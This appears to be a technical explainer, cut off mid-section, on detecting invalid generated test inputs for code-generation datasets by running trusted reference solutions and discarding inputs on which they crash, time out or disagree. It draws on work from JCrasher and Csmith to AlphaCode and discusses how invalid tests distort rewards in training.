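# Detecting invalid generated test inputs by reference-solution crashes and disagreement

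## Valid and invalid test inputs, and what reference solutions can reveal about them

Automatic test generators often produce inputs that break the rules of the programming problem. An easy way to catch these inputs is to run several trusted solutions on each one and discard it if any solution crashes, runs out of time or prints a different answer from the others. This technique is used mostly for datasets of competitive programming problems. Researchers use these datasets to measure how well language models write code and to train the models by rewarding programs that pass the tests.

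Such datasets need generated tests because contest sites keep most of their tests private or show them only in part. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated extra tests for the CodeContests dataset. They ran 30 correct solutions on every new input and kept the input only if all 30 printed the same output. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also kept only the generated tests on which human solutions agreed.

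### The judge, an example problem and three solutions

In a programming contest, entrants submit programs to an automatic judge, which runs each program on tests the entrants cannot see. Each test consists of an input and a stored expected output. To earn the verdict Accepted, a program must give an acceptable output on every test within the time and memory limits. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) lists the other usual verdicts as Wrong Answer, Time Limit Exceeded, Memory Limit Exceeded and Runtime Error. A Runtime Error means that the program crashed, for example by dividing by zero.

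The running example is a small problem. Its input is a target t and a nondecreasing list of n integers, where n is at least 1 and no integer exceeds 2,000,000,000. The program must print YES if two elements at different positions sum to t, and NO otherwise.

The conditions on n, on the size of the integers and on their order are constraints. An input is valid if it satisfies every constraint and invalid if it breaks any of them. The valid inputs make up the problem's input domain. The ordering of the list is also a precondition, a condition the caller must meet for the program's behaviour to be specified. For tests of single functions, benchmark builders sometimes write preconditions into the code as assertions such as `assert n > 0`. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice.

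Three correct programs solve the example problem:

- **A (two pointers)** starts with one pointer at each end of the list and adds the two elements. If the sum is too small it moves the left pointer right, and if the sum is too large it moves the right pointer left. It stops when the sum equals t or the pointers meet. It needs a sorted list.
- **B (hash set)** walks through the list, remembers every element it has passed, and checks whether t minus the current element is among them. It works in any order.
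- **C (binary search)** takes each element in turn and searches the part of the list to its right for t minus that element. It needs a sorted list.

On the list [1, 3, 4, 8] with t = 7, all three print YES, because 3 and 4 sum to 7. The statement specifies no answer for [8, 3, 4, 8] with the same target, because that list is out of order. A program that prints NO or crashes on it is therefore still correct, even though YES looks like the natural answer.

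A reference solution is a program that people trust to be correct, usually because it passed an official judge or an earlier test suite. Running it on a new input gives the expected output. For instance, the language model prompt in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) includes one solution that a contest judge had accepted and labels it the "trusted oracle".

Judges also use two kinds of helper program. A checker determines whether an output is acceptable when several outputs are correct. A validator reads an input and checks whether it meets the stated constraints, without solving the problem. For the running example, a validator would read n, confirm that exactly n integers follow, and compare each with the limit and with its predecessor. Codeforces, a large contest site, requires a validator for every problem it hosts and warns in its guidance that even experienced problem setters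 produce invalid tests.

### Why generators break constraints

The simplest generators use no information about the problem. Li and colleagues mutated existing inputs by flipping bits, randomly raising or lowering integers, or swapping and changing characters. Raising the first element of [1, 3, 4, 8] to 8 gives the unsorted list above. If a mutation instead raises n from 4 to 5, a program will try to read a fifth integer that does not exist. Fuzzers, which mutate inputs in bulk to find crashes, have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues note that the standard mutations in the fuzzer AFL++ suit compact formats such as images and will produce many invalid inputs for contest problems, so they had a language model write a separate mutator for each problem.

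Random generation does no better when a constraint relates elements to each other. For example, ten distinct integers in random order are sorted with probability 1/10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million.

A language model can at least read the constraints, but its output may still violate them, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeContests+*. A model that types out inputs directly also cannot produce a very large one, such as a graph with a million vertices. *CodeContests+* instead has the model write a generator program, which can produce any number of inputs of any size. This approach is now common. The model may still overlook a constraint while writing the program, and the mistake then recurs across inputs. For example, a generator without the line that sorts the list will produce unsorted lists on nearly every run.

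Some constraints are easy to overlook because an input can break them even when each number is within its allowed range. A contest problem that Li and colleagues reprint gives two strings per case, each up to 100,000 characters long, and caps the total length over all cases at 200,000. A generator that gives every string its maximum length reaches the cap with the first case and exceeds it with the second. Other constraints require mathematics to check. Zhou and colleagues show a problem that asks for two perpendicular segments of length at least K inside an X by Y box, with a guarantee that an answer exists. If X and Y are both 4, the box's diagonal is about 5.66, so K = 5 is valid but K = 6 is not, although all three numbers are within the printed ranges.

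Test writers also deliberately choose inputs near the edge of the domain because wrong programs tend to fail there, and a small mistake can make such an input invalid. In Fu, Yang and colleagues' *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), one of the two generators for each problem is meant to produce corner cases, which the paper describes as including empty inputs, extreme values and, explicitly, invalid inputs.

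### What an invalid test does to a reward

When people train a language model on such problems, the tests replace the judge. Wang and colleagues used a typical reward, giving a program +1 if it passed all tests and −1 otherwise. Suppose the suite contains [8, 3, 4, 8] with target 7 and that program B supplied the expected output, YES. Program A prints NO, so this one bad test changes the reward for a correct program from +1 to −1. Training will then push the model away from two pointers and towards hash sets for a reason unrelated to correctness. Zhou and colleagues describe the effect as "punishing valid lines of reasoning", and they blame invalid inputs for many of the correct programs that existing datasets reject.

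Training methods of this kind usually sample a group of programs for the same problem and compare each program's reward with the group's average. If every program in the group fails because of bad tests, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Wang and colleagues hold that incorrect tests also let wrong programs through. Under an all-or-nothing reward, this happens indirectly. Adding a test can only cause more rejections, but the number of tests is limited. Li and colleagues stopped at 200 generated tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem, so an invalid input may take the place of a valid one that would have exposed a wrong program. When the reward is the share of tests passed, the effect is direct, because a wrong program gains credit whenever it happens to match an invalid test's meaningless expected output.

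### The rule and the reasoning behind it

A faultless validator for every problem would identify every invalid input, but in large datasets the validators are written by a language model that reads the same problem statement as the generator. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) uses a language model to write a function that filters out invalid inputs. *CodeContests+* takes a similar approach, and *CodeHacker* (2026) shows faulty *CodeContests+* validators for two Codeforces problems.

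Validators that omit a constraint are especially hard to catch. Wang and colleagues ran each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, and Yang and colleagues ran theirs on the official tests. Those inputs are all valid, so they can expose a validator that rejects valid inputs but not one that accepts invalid ones. Zhou and colleagues tested candidate validators on 30 inputs just outside the domain, but a language model wrote those inputs too.

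Reference solutions, by contrast, already exist for most contest problems, and their authors worked from the statement independently of the generator. Fu and colleagues therefore replaced the validator with two reference solutions, while Yang and colleagues applied both filters, one after the other.

The simplest form of the heuristic, the unanimity rule, runs k reference solutions on an input x under the problem's time and memory limits. It flags x if any solution crashes or runs out of time, or if any two outputs differ. Otherwise it keeps x and stores the common output as the expected output. A looser version, the majority rule, keeps x if more than half of the solutions give the same output, and stores that output.

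The heuristic follows from the definition of a correct program. Let $D$ be the input domain and let $f(x)$ be the right output for each $x$ in $D$. A program is correct if, for every $x$ in $D$, it finishes within the limits and prints $f(x)$. It may do anything when $x$ is outside $D$. If all k solutions are correct and $x$ is in $D$, they all finish and print $f(x)$, so there is no crash or disagreement. A crash or disagreement among correct solutions therefore means that $x$ is outside $D$. Yang and colleagues give the same intuition, that all correct solutions should be able to process a well-formed input.

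Solutions can also agree on an input outside $D$, so agreement doesn't show that the input is valid. Whether they differ depends on how each one uses the violated constraint. On [8, 3, 4, 8] with target 7, program A starts with 8 + 8, finds the sum too large, and moves its right pointer down past the 4 and the 3 until the pointers meet, then prints NO. Program B reads the 3 and then the 4 and prints YES. Program C reaches the 3 and searches [4, 8] for a 4. It also prints YES, because that part of the list happens to be sorted. The unanimity rule flags the input. The majority rule would keep it with YES as the expected output, creating a test that rejects program A.

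The list [1, 3, 4, 3], with the same target, is also out of order. But A finds 4 + 3, B and C also find a pair, and all three print YES, so neither rule flags the input.

### Three hidden premises

The argument assumes that the references are correct on x. An Accepted verdict doesn't guarantee this, because it means only that the program passed the judge's tests. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports a USA Computing Olympiad submission that scored 100 on the official tests but contains a loop that compares all identical entries with one another. On a valid input with 200,000 identical entries, the loop runs 40 billion times and the program exceeds the time limit. If that submission were among the references, the filter would discard this input even though it is valid and exposes the submission's fault.

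In some datasets, the reference solutions were checked against the same tests that the new tests are meant to improve on. Fu and colleagues, for example, confirmed their reference solutions by running them on the tests already supplied with each problem. Those tests may miss errors, so a faulty reference could pass them. Several references can also share a bug, in which case adding more references may not help.

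The argument also holds only if each input has a single correct output $f(x)$ for the solutions to agree on. Many contest problems allow more than one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a topological sort, which lists the nodes of a directed graph so that every arrow points forward. A graph with n nodes can have up to n! correct answers. Decimal rounding and flexible output formats cause the same problem. If the running example accepted "Yes" as well as "YES", two correct references could disagree on every input whose answer is yes. Yang and colleagues removed problems with several correct outputs before making any comparisons. The other remedy is to replace literal comparison with a checker that decides whether each output is acceptable.

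Finally, the machine has to perform consistently from run to run, because a busy processor can cause a timeout just as a bad input can. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged code on the machines they were also using for training, its speed ranking against a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, and they moved the timed runs to a separate cluster. That figure measures changes in ranking rather than timeouts, and a generous time limit would absorb much of such noise, but a reference that normally finishes just inside the limit may pass on one run and time out on the next.

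Chambon and colleagues write that a new failure may point to an invalid test, a mislabelled solution or an unsuitable problem. These causes are hard to tell apart in practice because the filter records only that something failed.

### The four possible outcomes

Every input is either valid or invalid, and the filter either flags it or does not. The table shows these four combinations for the unanimity rule, with an example of each from the running problem.

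| | Flagged, so discarded | Not flagged, so kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid input** | **Error: wrongly discarded.** [2000000000, 2000000000], t = 4000000000, if A adds in 32-bit integers | Right decision. [1, 3, 4, 8], t = 7 |
| **Invalid input** | Right decision. [8, 3, 4, 8], t = 7 | **Error: wrongly kept.** [1, 3, 4, 3], t = 7 |

A valid input can be wrongly discarded if program A adds the two elements as signed 32-bit integers. That type can't hold a value above 2,147,483,647, so in a language such as Java the sum wraps round to −294,967,296 and A prints NO. B and C print YES if they calculate in 64 bits. The rule discards the input because the programs disagree, even though the input obeys every constraint and has exposed a fault in a reference solution.

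The method discards valid inputs only when one of the three premises fails, so better references, a checker and a more stable machine can in principle eliminate this error. It can still keep invalid inputs when all three premises hold, because correct programs may agree on them, either by accident or because they handle the broken constraint in the same way.

Keeping an invalid input can make correct programs fail, which lowers the suite's true positive rate (the share of correct programs it accepts). Discarding a valid one may lower the true negative rate (the share of incorrect programs the suite rejects), because that input can no longer catch incorrect programs.

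## When a crash or timeout suggests an invalid input

The unanimity rule treats all failures of a reference solution alike, although some are much better evidence of an invalid input than others. The table lists the main kinds of crash, each with an invalid input for the running problem that could cause it and a valid input that could cause it in a faulty or wasteful program. From here on, suppose the statement also caps n at 200,000.

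| Failure | Invalid input | Valid input |
|---|---|---|
| Parse error | n = 5, followed by only four integers | The list spread over two lines, if the statement leaves the layout open and the program reads one line |
| Failed argument check | [8, 3, 4, 8], if the program first asserts that the list is sorted | [3, 3], if the assertion mistakenly requires each element to exceed the one before |
| Index or null error | n = 0, if the program reads the first element | n = 1, if the program reads a second element |
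| Division by zero | n = 0, if the program computes an average | [3, 3, 3], if program C guesses where to search by dividing by the gap between the largest and smallest elements |
| Stack overflow | Ten million integers, if program A calls itself at every pointer move | 200,000 integers, with the same program |
| Memory limit | Ten million integers, if program B's hash set outgrows the limit | 200,000 integers, if the program stores the sum of every pair |

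A parse error is good evidence of an invalid input because the program fails before it starts solving the problem, so a mistake in its algorithm can't be the cause. The main alternative explanation is that the program is written for a different input layout. Python programs often read one line at a time, while C++ programs usually skip both spaces and line breaks.

Index, null and division errors are weaker evidence of an invalid input because they arise inside the algorithm, where a bad program can cause the same errors. A stack overflow or memory-limit error shows only that the run needed more space than it had, and the limit varies with the setup. Python, for instance, stops a program at about 1,000 nested calls unless the programmer raises the limit.

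The language also affects whether a program crashes. A Python or Java program stops when it reads past the end of a list, but a C++ program often reads a stray value from memory and continues. By default, a C++ program also raises no error when it runs out of integers to read. A filter that relies on C++ reference solutions will therefore detect fewer crashes on malformed inputs than one that relies on Python solutions.

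### Deliberate rejections and accidental crashes

A failed argument check differs from other crashes because a programmer wrote the check deliberately. If a reference's opening assertion that the list is sorted fails, its author considered unsorted lists invalid. The author may have misread the statement, as in the [3, 3] example. An assertion can also test the program's own intermediate results, and then a failure suggests a bug in the program. Contest solutions seldom check their inputs, since the judge is supposed to supply only valid ones, so most reference crashes are accidental.

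Software testers faced this problem long before language models wrote tests. In the early 2000s, they had tools that called Java methods at random and checked for exceptions. These tools had no reference solutions, so an exception could mean either a bug in the program under test or a call that broke an unwritten precondition.

Csallner and Smaragdakis (2004), in *JCrasher*, used the type of exception and the method that threw it to decide between these explanations. Their tool applies three main rules:

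- A bad array index, a division by zero or a negative array size counts as a bug in the method under test.
- An `IllegalArgumentException`, which is Java's usual way of rejecting a call, counts as an invalid input if the method under test or one of its non-public helpers threw it. If it came from another public method, it counts as a bug, because the method under test should not have passed on bad arguments. Null pointer errors follow the same rule.
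- A checked exception, which a method must declare in advance, never counts as a bug, since it may be part of the method's contract.

JCrasher attributes a crash from a bad array index to the program, whereas the reference filter attributes it to the input. This is because Csallner and Smaragdakis wanted public methods to detect bad arguments early and counted a failure to do so as a weakness. Dataset builders, by contrast, start from solutions they already trust, and contest solutions are not required to check their input.

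Csallner and Smaragdakis tried the tool on eight classes: one from a benchmark program, six from student homework, and a small stack. Its 17,047 tests produced 13,735 crashes. The rules, and a step that merged crashes with identical call histories, reduced these to 23 reports. Four to six of the 23 were bugs, depending on how one counts two doubtful cases. The sample is small, and the homework was chosen to cover every type of exception, so the proportion is weak evidence about other code.

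One student's pattern-matching method crashed with a bad array index when both the list and the pattern were [0], which is a valid input. It crashed in a similar way on an empty pattern, which arguably broke a precondition. Another student's method crashed on a length of −1. This input was valid, although it looks invalid, because the homework handout told students to return an empty array for negative lengths. Without the handout, the exception type would not have been enough to tell whether the input was valid in either student's case.

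The benchmark program crashed immediately when given a drawing canvas with width −1 and height 1, because it tried to create an array of size −1. When both dimensions were −1, their product was 1, so the program created the array and crashed only later, when it tried to draw a pixel. If the test had stopped after creating the canvas, the invalid dimensions would have caused no failure.

### Using past behaviour to recognise misuse

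Pacheco (2005), in *Eclat*, added evidence from the program's earlier runs. Eclat, which Pacheco developed with Michael Ernst, first runs a set of passing tests and infers properties that held whenever a method started or finished. For a stack, one such property might be that the number of elements is never negative. The tool then runs new inputs and records which properties fail:

| Properties that fail at the start | Properties that fail at the end | Eclat's label |
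|---|---|---|
| None | None | Normal |
| None | Some | Fault-revealing |
| Some | None | Normal, but new |
| Some | Some | Illegal |

An input that violates only the starting properties counts as normal because the program handled it. An input that causes a serious exception can also be labeled fault-revealing, even when every property holds.

Pacheco checked Eclat's labels against formal specifications, most of which he and his colleagues wrote for the purpose. On average, 24% of the generated inputs were truly illegal and 2.3% revealed a fault. When Eclat labelled an input illegal, the label was right 78% of the time. The proportions in the thesis imply that Eclat labelled about 16% of the fault-revealing inputs illegal and so discarded them. Pacheco gives 59% as the share of fault-revealing inputs that Eclat recognised, but the share calculated from the same proportions is about 26%.

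Eclat still did better than exceptions alone. Of the few inputs it selected for a person to inspect, 30% revealed a fault, compared with 0.92% for JCrasher on the same programs. However, 38% of the inputs Eclat selected were illegal.

Eclat's mistakes depended partly on the tests it started from. One of the programs was a stack that accepts any sequence of calls with any arguments, so no input could be illegal. Eclat still labelled many inputs illegal, because the starting tests covered too little of the stack's behaviour and the properties it inferred were too narrow.

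### False alarms when nobody states the preconditions

Randoop, another random test generator for Java, classifies each test as error-revealing, expected behaviour or invalid. It leaves more of the decision to its users, who can change how it classifies exceptions. According to the manual for version 4.3.3 (Randoop, 2024), no exception counts as an error by default, because the method may have a precondition that the tool has no way to detect. The manual's example is a binary search that, like program C, needs a sorted list.

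Randoop discards tests it labels invalid and keeps those it labels expected, which it uses to check that later versions of the program behave the same way, even when that behaviour is an exception. The reference filter has no equivalent of the "expected" label, since a crash is never an acceptable answer to a valid contest input.

Sometimes a series of calls runs normally on its own but runs out of memory or stack space as part of a longer test. Randoop always classifies such a failure as invalid, according to *Class ValidityCheckingGenerator*, a page of its technical documentation. This rule avoids false alarms, but "invalid" here means that the test is unreliable, and the calls themselves may not have broken any precondition.

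An experiment with an earlier version of Randoop, which reported exceptions as failures, shows why its developers are so cautious. In *Search-Based System Testing* (2012), Gross, Fraser and Zeller ran it on five open-source Java programs and found that all 181 failures it reported were false alarms. Their technical report, *Exploring Realistic Program Behavior* (2012), gives the details. The programs were an address book, a calculator and simple office applications, and Randoop ran on each for 15 minutes with its default settings. The researchers traced each failure to its cause, which took three to four minutes, and checked whether any user action could trigger it.

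The 181 failures came from 25 causes. Four were misuses of Java's own library, and the rest were misuses of the programs' classes. All 112 failures in the address book had the same cause. The tests created two address books and used a category from one in the other, but the real application creates only one address book.

Gross and colleagues' own tool, which generates clicks and keystrokes instead of method calls, did find six real errors in the same five programs. In the address book, for example, pressing "Apply" with no contact selected caused a null pointer error. A program has to handle any input that arrives through its user interface, so a crash caused by such input is always a bug in the program.

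This was a small study of one generator, and its definition of a false alarm depends on the caller. A programmer who reused the address book class in another application might have good reason to create two address books. Contest problems avoid this ambiguity because the problem statement defines the valid inputs for everyone.

### When the crashing program is the one under test

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) uses a crash rule like the reference filter's but applies it to a program that may be wrong. Its method, TRAILS, tries to determine from a program's specification whether the program is correct, without existing tests or a reference solution. A language model derives scenarios from the specification and writes inputs for each one. TRAILS runs the program on these inputs and treats any unhandled crash as a sign that the input is invalid.

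The model then tries to repair the input, on the assumption that the program is correct. In the experiments it had at most three attempts, and if none produced an input that ran, TRAILS skipped the scenario. Finally, the model judges whether each remaining input-output pair fits the specification, and TRAILS accepts the program if enough pairs do.

Tambon and Papadakis concede that the rule may exclude valid and relevant inputs. They defend it by arguing that either flawed code or a bad input can cause a crash, and that it isn't easy to tell which did.

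Excluding inputs that crash can hide a real bug, as happened with one program that TRAILS misjudged. The task was to find the smallest number of steps that turn a number x into a number y. The program worked when x was no greater than y, but when x was greater it called itself endlessly and crashed. TRAILS had identified x > y as a scenario worth testing, but every input in that scenario crashed, so none of them reached the final judgement. The program handled the other scenarios correctly, so TRAILS accepted it.

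The inference is much weaker here than for a trusted reference. The reference filter relies on its programs being correct, but TRAILS can't, because it has to determine whether the program is correct. Tambon and Papadakis took one correct and one incorrect program for each task where they could, so a large share of their programs were known to be wrong. An incorrect program is more likely than an accepted one to crash on a valid input, and when it does, the rule removes evidence that the program is wrong.

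TRAILS stops and declares the program incorrect if several scenarios in a row produce no usable input. This can catch a program that crashes on almost every input, but not one that crashes only when x > y.

The repair attempts also give some indication of the cause. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems with programs written by a language model, TRAILS used significantly more computation on incorrect programs than on correct ones. Tambon and Papadakis attribute much of the extra computation to repairs of inputs that were already valid. They found no significant difference on CoCoClaNeL, which pairs Codeforces problems with human solutions. Most repairs there dealt with format mistakes, such as the wrong number of values.

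### Timeouts

A timeout shows only that the program was still running when the limit expired. The input may be too large, such as a list of ten million integers when the cap is 200,000. It may also have sent the program into an infinite loop. For example, a program can find the greatest common divisor of two positive integers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. If one of them is 0, the subtraction changes nothing and the loop never ends.

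Valid inputs can cause timeouts too. An accepted reference, like the Olympiad submission mentioned earlier, may be too slow on some of them. A program that compares every pair in a list of 200,000 integers makes about 20 billion comparisons. A Python program can also take many times longer than the same algorithm in C++, so it may exceed a time limit that the organisers set for C++. Other jobs on the machine may also slow the run.

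Any fixed limit will misclassify some inputs. Eclat stops any run that reaches five seconds and labels its input illegal or fault-revealing, depending on whether the starting properties held. Pacheco acknowledges that inputs whose runs are slow but correct also get one of these labels. Fu and colleagues limit both time and memory for their reference solutions, so their filter has the same ambiguity.

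Repeating the run on an idle machine tests whether load caused the timeout. If the program now finishes well within the time limit, the timeout is no longer a reason to suspect the input. If it times out again, load is an unlikely cause, but the other explanations are still possible.

Raising the time limit helps distinguish a slow run from an endless one. If the reference exceeds a two-second limit but finishes in 2.3 seconds when the limit is raised, it was not in an infinite loop, and its output can be compared with the others. A program still running after 200 seconds may be stuck in a loop, but no finite limit can prove that it will never stop. A Python program making 20 billion comparisons would also run for more than 200 seconds.

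A faster reference can show whether the problem is solvable within the original time limit on that input. If the program that compares every pair times out and program A finishes in a fraction of a second, the slow algorithm explains the timeout. But the input could still be invalid, because program A makes only one pass through the list and may also process two million integers, ten times the cap, in time. Catching that requires comparing n with the limit in the statement.

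### One reference crashes, or all of them do

An invalid input can make one reference crash while the others print the same output, even though this pattern suggests a fault in the program that crashed. This can happen when only one program is sensitive to the broken constraint. Suppose program A is in Java and reads each element as a 32-bit integer, while B and C are in Python, where integers have no fixed size. If the list contains 3,000,000,000, which is above the problem's limit, A crashes while reading it and the other two continue. A's crash correctly indicates that the input is invalid.

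On a valid list of 200,000 integers, program B alone might exceed a tight memory limit because its hash set needs more space than the list itself. Again, one reference fails and two agree. The unanimity rule discards both this valid input and the earlier invalid one, while the majority rule keeps both, so each rule is wrong about one input.

When every reference solution crashes on an input, the cause is probably something they share. The input may be invalid, a memory limit or other machine setting may be too low for all of them, or every program may contain the same mistake. A shared mistake is less likely the more independently the programmers worked, but it is possible even on a very simple input.

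The running problem allows n = 1, as in the list [5] with t = 10. There is no second element to add, so the answer is NO, and programs A, B and C as described earlier all print it. But suppose each program began with a shortcut that reads the first two elements and prints YES immediately if they sum to t. The shortcut does no harm when n is 2 or more, so all three programs would still have been accepted if the judge never tested n = 1. On [5], all three would crash in Python or Java when they tried to read the missing second element.

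A simple record of the three crashes would look the same as the record for n = 5 followed by only four integers. The crash details would differ, because the programs fail on the malformed input while reading it, but fail on [5] in the shortcut, after reading all the input. A validator would also accept [5], since n meets the minimum, exactly one integer follows, and that integer is below the limit.

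The unanimity rule discards [5] because the references crashed, and the majority rule discards it because there is no output to store. If no other test has n = 1, the finished suite will accept any new submission whose only mistake is the same shortcut. Both rules would still discard the input if we added a fourth reference that correctly prints NO, because three of the four programs would still crash.

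## When reference solutions disagree

Reference solutions can also finish within the limits but print different outputs. The reason is seldom clear from the outputs alone, as two inputs for the running problem show.

On the unsorted list [3, 1, 2] with t = 3, program A starts with 3 + 2, which is too large. It moves its right pointer to the 1, but 3 + 1 is also too large, and it prints NO when the pointers meet. Program B has already passed the 1 when it reaches the 2, so it prints YES. Program C searches [1, 2] for a 0 without success, then finds a 2 in [2] and prints YES.

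On the valid list [2000000000, 2000000000] with t = 4,000,000,000, A prints NO if it adds in 32 bits, while B and C print YES. These are the same outputs as on [3, 1, 2], but the cause is now a bug in A rather than an invalid input. The unanimity rule discards both lists. The majority rule keeps both and stores YES, which is correct for the valid list but meaningless for [3, 1, 2].

The majority answer on an invalid input can also be either YES or NO. In [9, 4, 8, 5, 2] with t = 6, the 4 and the 2 sum to 6, and B prints YES. A prints NO because the 9 at the front makes every sum it tries too large. C takes the 4 and searches [8, 5, 2] for a 2, but it checks the middle element first, finds a 5, and moves left, away from the 2. It also prints NO, so the majority rule stores NO. A suite containing both unsorted lists would reject A on one and B on the other, although neither program has to handle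 unsorted lists.

### Causes of disagreement and their signs

An invalid input is one of six common causes of disagreement. The table gives an example of each and a sign that points to it.

| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | [3, 1, 2], t = 3 | The programs agree again once someone repairs the input, here by sorting the list |
| Bug in some references | [2000000000, 2000000000], t = 4,000,000,000 | The same programs fail on other valid inputs with the same feature, here a sum above 2,147,483,647 |
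| Several correct answers | The program must print the positions of a pair. On [1, 2, 3, 4] with t = 5, A prints 1 and 4, and B prints 2 and 3 | Outputs differ on many inputs, and each one satisfies the statement |
| Rounding or formatting | "Yes" and "YES", or 0.3333 and 0.33333 | Outputs match if the comparison ignores letter case, spacing and the last digits |
| Nondeterminism | A program picks a random pair to print | One program prints different outputs on two runs of the same input |
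| Solution wrongly labelled correct | A program that lets one element count twice, so that [2, 5] with t = 4 gives YES | The program disagrees often, even on small and ordinary inputs |

These signs can mislead. Repairing an input may also remove whatever triggered a bug. The last cause also overlaps with the second, since any reference with a bug is strictly speaking mislabeled. In practice they differ in how often the program fails. A program that keeps its sum in 32 bits can pass thousands of tests with small numbers, so a weak test suite is enough to explain why it was labeled correct. A program that counts one element twice would fail almost any reasonable suite, which suggests an error in the dataset's records.

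Chambon and colleagues look for patterns across many tests and solutions. If several varied tests reject the same family of solutions, they suspect a fault in that family. They suspect that a test is too slow, invalid or ambiguous if it alone rejects many trusted solutions. This is sensible as long as the tests' faults are independent. If the generator doesn't sort inputs that should be sorted, many different-looking tests will reject the two-pointer solutions, just as they would if the two-pointer algorithm were wrong.

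Nondeterminism is the easiest cause to test for, because it needs only a second run. In 2024, researchers studying repeated attempts by language models found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, had test suites that gave different results for the same code from run to run. Two tasks involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official solutions sorted the items before returning them, but some model-written solutions did not and passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order.

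### How compiler testers handle disagreement

Compiler testers have compared programs in this way since at least the 1990s. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes feeding the same randomly generated C program to several compilers and comparing the results. If one compiler gives a different result, it may have a bug. McKeeman called this differential testing.

In his setting, the invalid inputs are C programs whose behaviour the C standard does not fully determine. The standard leaves some operations undefined, such as shifting an integer by more than its width, and a compiler may do anything with a program that performs one. For other constructs, the standard lets each compiler choose among several behaviours. Two correct compilers can therefore disagree, so a disagreement is evidence of a bug only if the test program avoids all such constructs.

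McKeeman could not rule out undefined operations when generating the programs, because a generator that never risked one would also miss some valid C. Instead, whenever two compilers disagreed, his tool regenerated the program with each arithmetic operator replaced by a function that first tested whether the operation was allowed. If a test failed, the tool discarded the program. Otherwise, a person examined a shortened version. McKeeman was not interested in rounding differences, so his programs printed only a few significant digits of each decimal number.

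He also threw away any test on which one of the comparison compilers crashed or ran forever, because he wasn't trying to find bugs in those compilers. The unanimity rule likewise discards inputs that expose bugs in reference solutions, but a dataset builder loses more by doing this, since the discarded input might have caught the same bug in a later submission.

McKeeman kept the tests on which the compilers disagreed and discarded the rest, so an undefined program on which they all agreed did no harm. Dataset builders do the reverse, which limits how useful his check would be to them. Checking only the flagged inputs would help them recover valid ones, but it would leave in the finished suite every invalid input on which the references agree.

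Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, moved the validity check into test generation. Their generator, Csmith, writes C programs that have only one possible meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose. Csmith avoids them by analysing the code during generation, discarding any fragment it can't prove safe, and wrapping risky arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. If two compilers produce different checksums, at least one has a bug.

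This guarantee held only between compilers that made the same choices where the standard allows several, such as the width of an integer. The researchers thought it impossible to write realistic programs that did not depend on such choices, so they compared only compilers that agreed on them. The equivalent for contest problems would be an input on which correct solutions in different languages could give different answers. A good problem statement rules this out by defining the answer mathematically, so a 32-bit overflow in program A is a bug rather than a permitted variation.

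When Yang and colleagues tested three or more compilers with Csmith, they used a majority vote to guess which one was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years and never saw a majority agree on a wrong result, or even two unrelated compilers print the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They would have noticed a wrong majority, because they checked each failure by hand. But if every compiler had printed the same wrong output, there would have been no failure to check, and they acknowledge that their method can't detect this.

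They also reported no "interesting" split votes, meaning votes without a clear winner. But in *The problem with differential testing* (2013), Pascal Cuoq, a developer of the code analysis tool Frama-C, recalls a blog post by John Regehr of the Csmith team about a vote that split three to three. It isn't clear whether this happened before or after the 2011 paper. Cuoq notes that Frama-C would have broken the tie in favor of the correct answer.

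Cuoq's own example is a mistake that no vote would catch. He wrote a program to find pairs of numbers whose product changes when the computer rounds it twice instead of once. It should have printed a long list, but it printed nothing when compiled with either GCC or Clang. Both compilers had replaced the comparison of the two products with a comparison of one product with itself. He adds that both seemed to share a back end, LLVM, so a single bug may explain both failures.

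The Csmith team suggested that different compilers seldom share a bug because most bugs arise in a compiler's internal representation of the program, and these representations differ greatly. Contest solutions lack this variety because they are short, many use the same textbook algorithm, and many store numbers in the same 32-bit type. The compiler results are therefore weak evidence that a majority of reference solutions will be right.

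### AlphaCode's thirty solutions

When Li and colleagues built CodeContests in 2022, they used a very strict form of the unanimity rule, keeping a mutated input only if all 30 correct solutions produced the same output. They could not reach their target of 200 generated tests on 6.3% of problems, which they attribute to complex input formats. Almost any random change to an input in such a format breaks a constraint, so the time budget can run out before enough mutated inputs pass. Problems with several correct answers should cause the same shortage, because 30 solutions will rarely all give the same answer.

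The extra tests still helped reject wrong solutions. Before adding them, the researchers manually checked one of their model's passing solutions for each of 50 problems and judged 62% of them to be wrong. After they added the tests and removed problems that had too few, 4% of solutions in a new sample were wrong. Another 42% were correct but too slow, so the new inputs seldom tested speed rigorously.

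The rule was less successful at protecting correct programs. The researchers who found the unstable tests in SWE-bench Lite also examined the 122 CodeContests test problems for which the dataset lists correct Python solutions. On 35 of them, or 29%, listed solutions failed the problem's own tests. The researchers attribute these failures to problems that allow several outputs but store only one, and to mutated inputs that break the problem statement's rules, such as a zero where it requires a positive integer. They do not count how many of the 35 problems belong to each cause, so the result can't show how common invalid inputs are.

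Correct solutions can fail the dataset's tests even though 30 correct solutions had to agree on every mutated input. That rule did not apply to the tests from the contest site, which can also store only one of several valid answers. The dataset lists nearly 200 correct solutions per test problem on average, so most were not among the 30. A solution outside the 30 may use an algorithm that none of them used, so it can fail on an invalid input that the 30 agreed on. A later count found that about a third of the dataset's mutated tests fail a check against the constraints.

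### Klear-CodeTest's two solutions and feedback loop

Fu and colleagues require agreement between only two reference solutions. For each problem, a language model writes one generator that produces 80 regular candidate inputs and another that produces 20 corner cases. The system first runs the generators without time or memory limits to check whether they work. It then runs both references on each candidate under the problem's limits and keeps the input if their outputs match.

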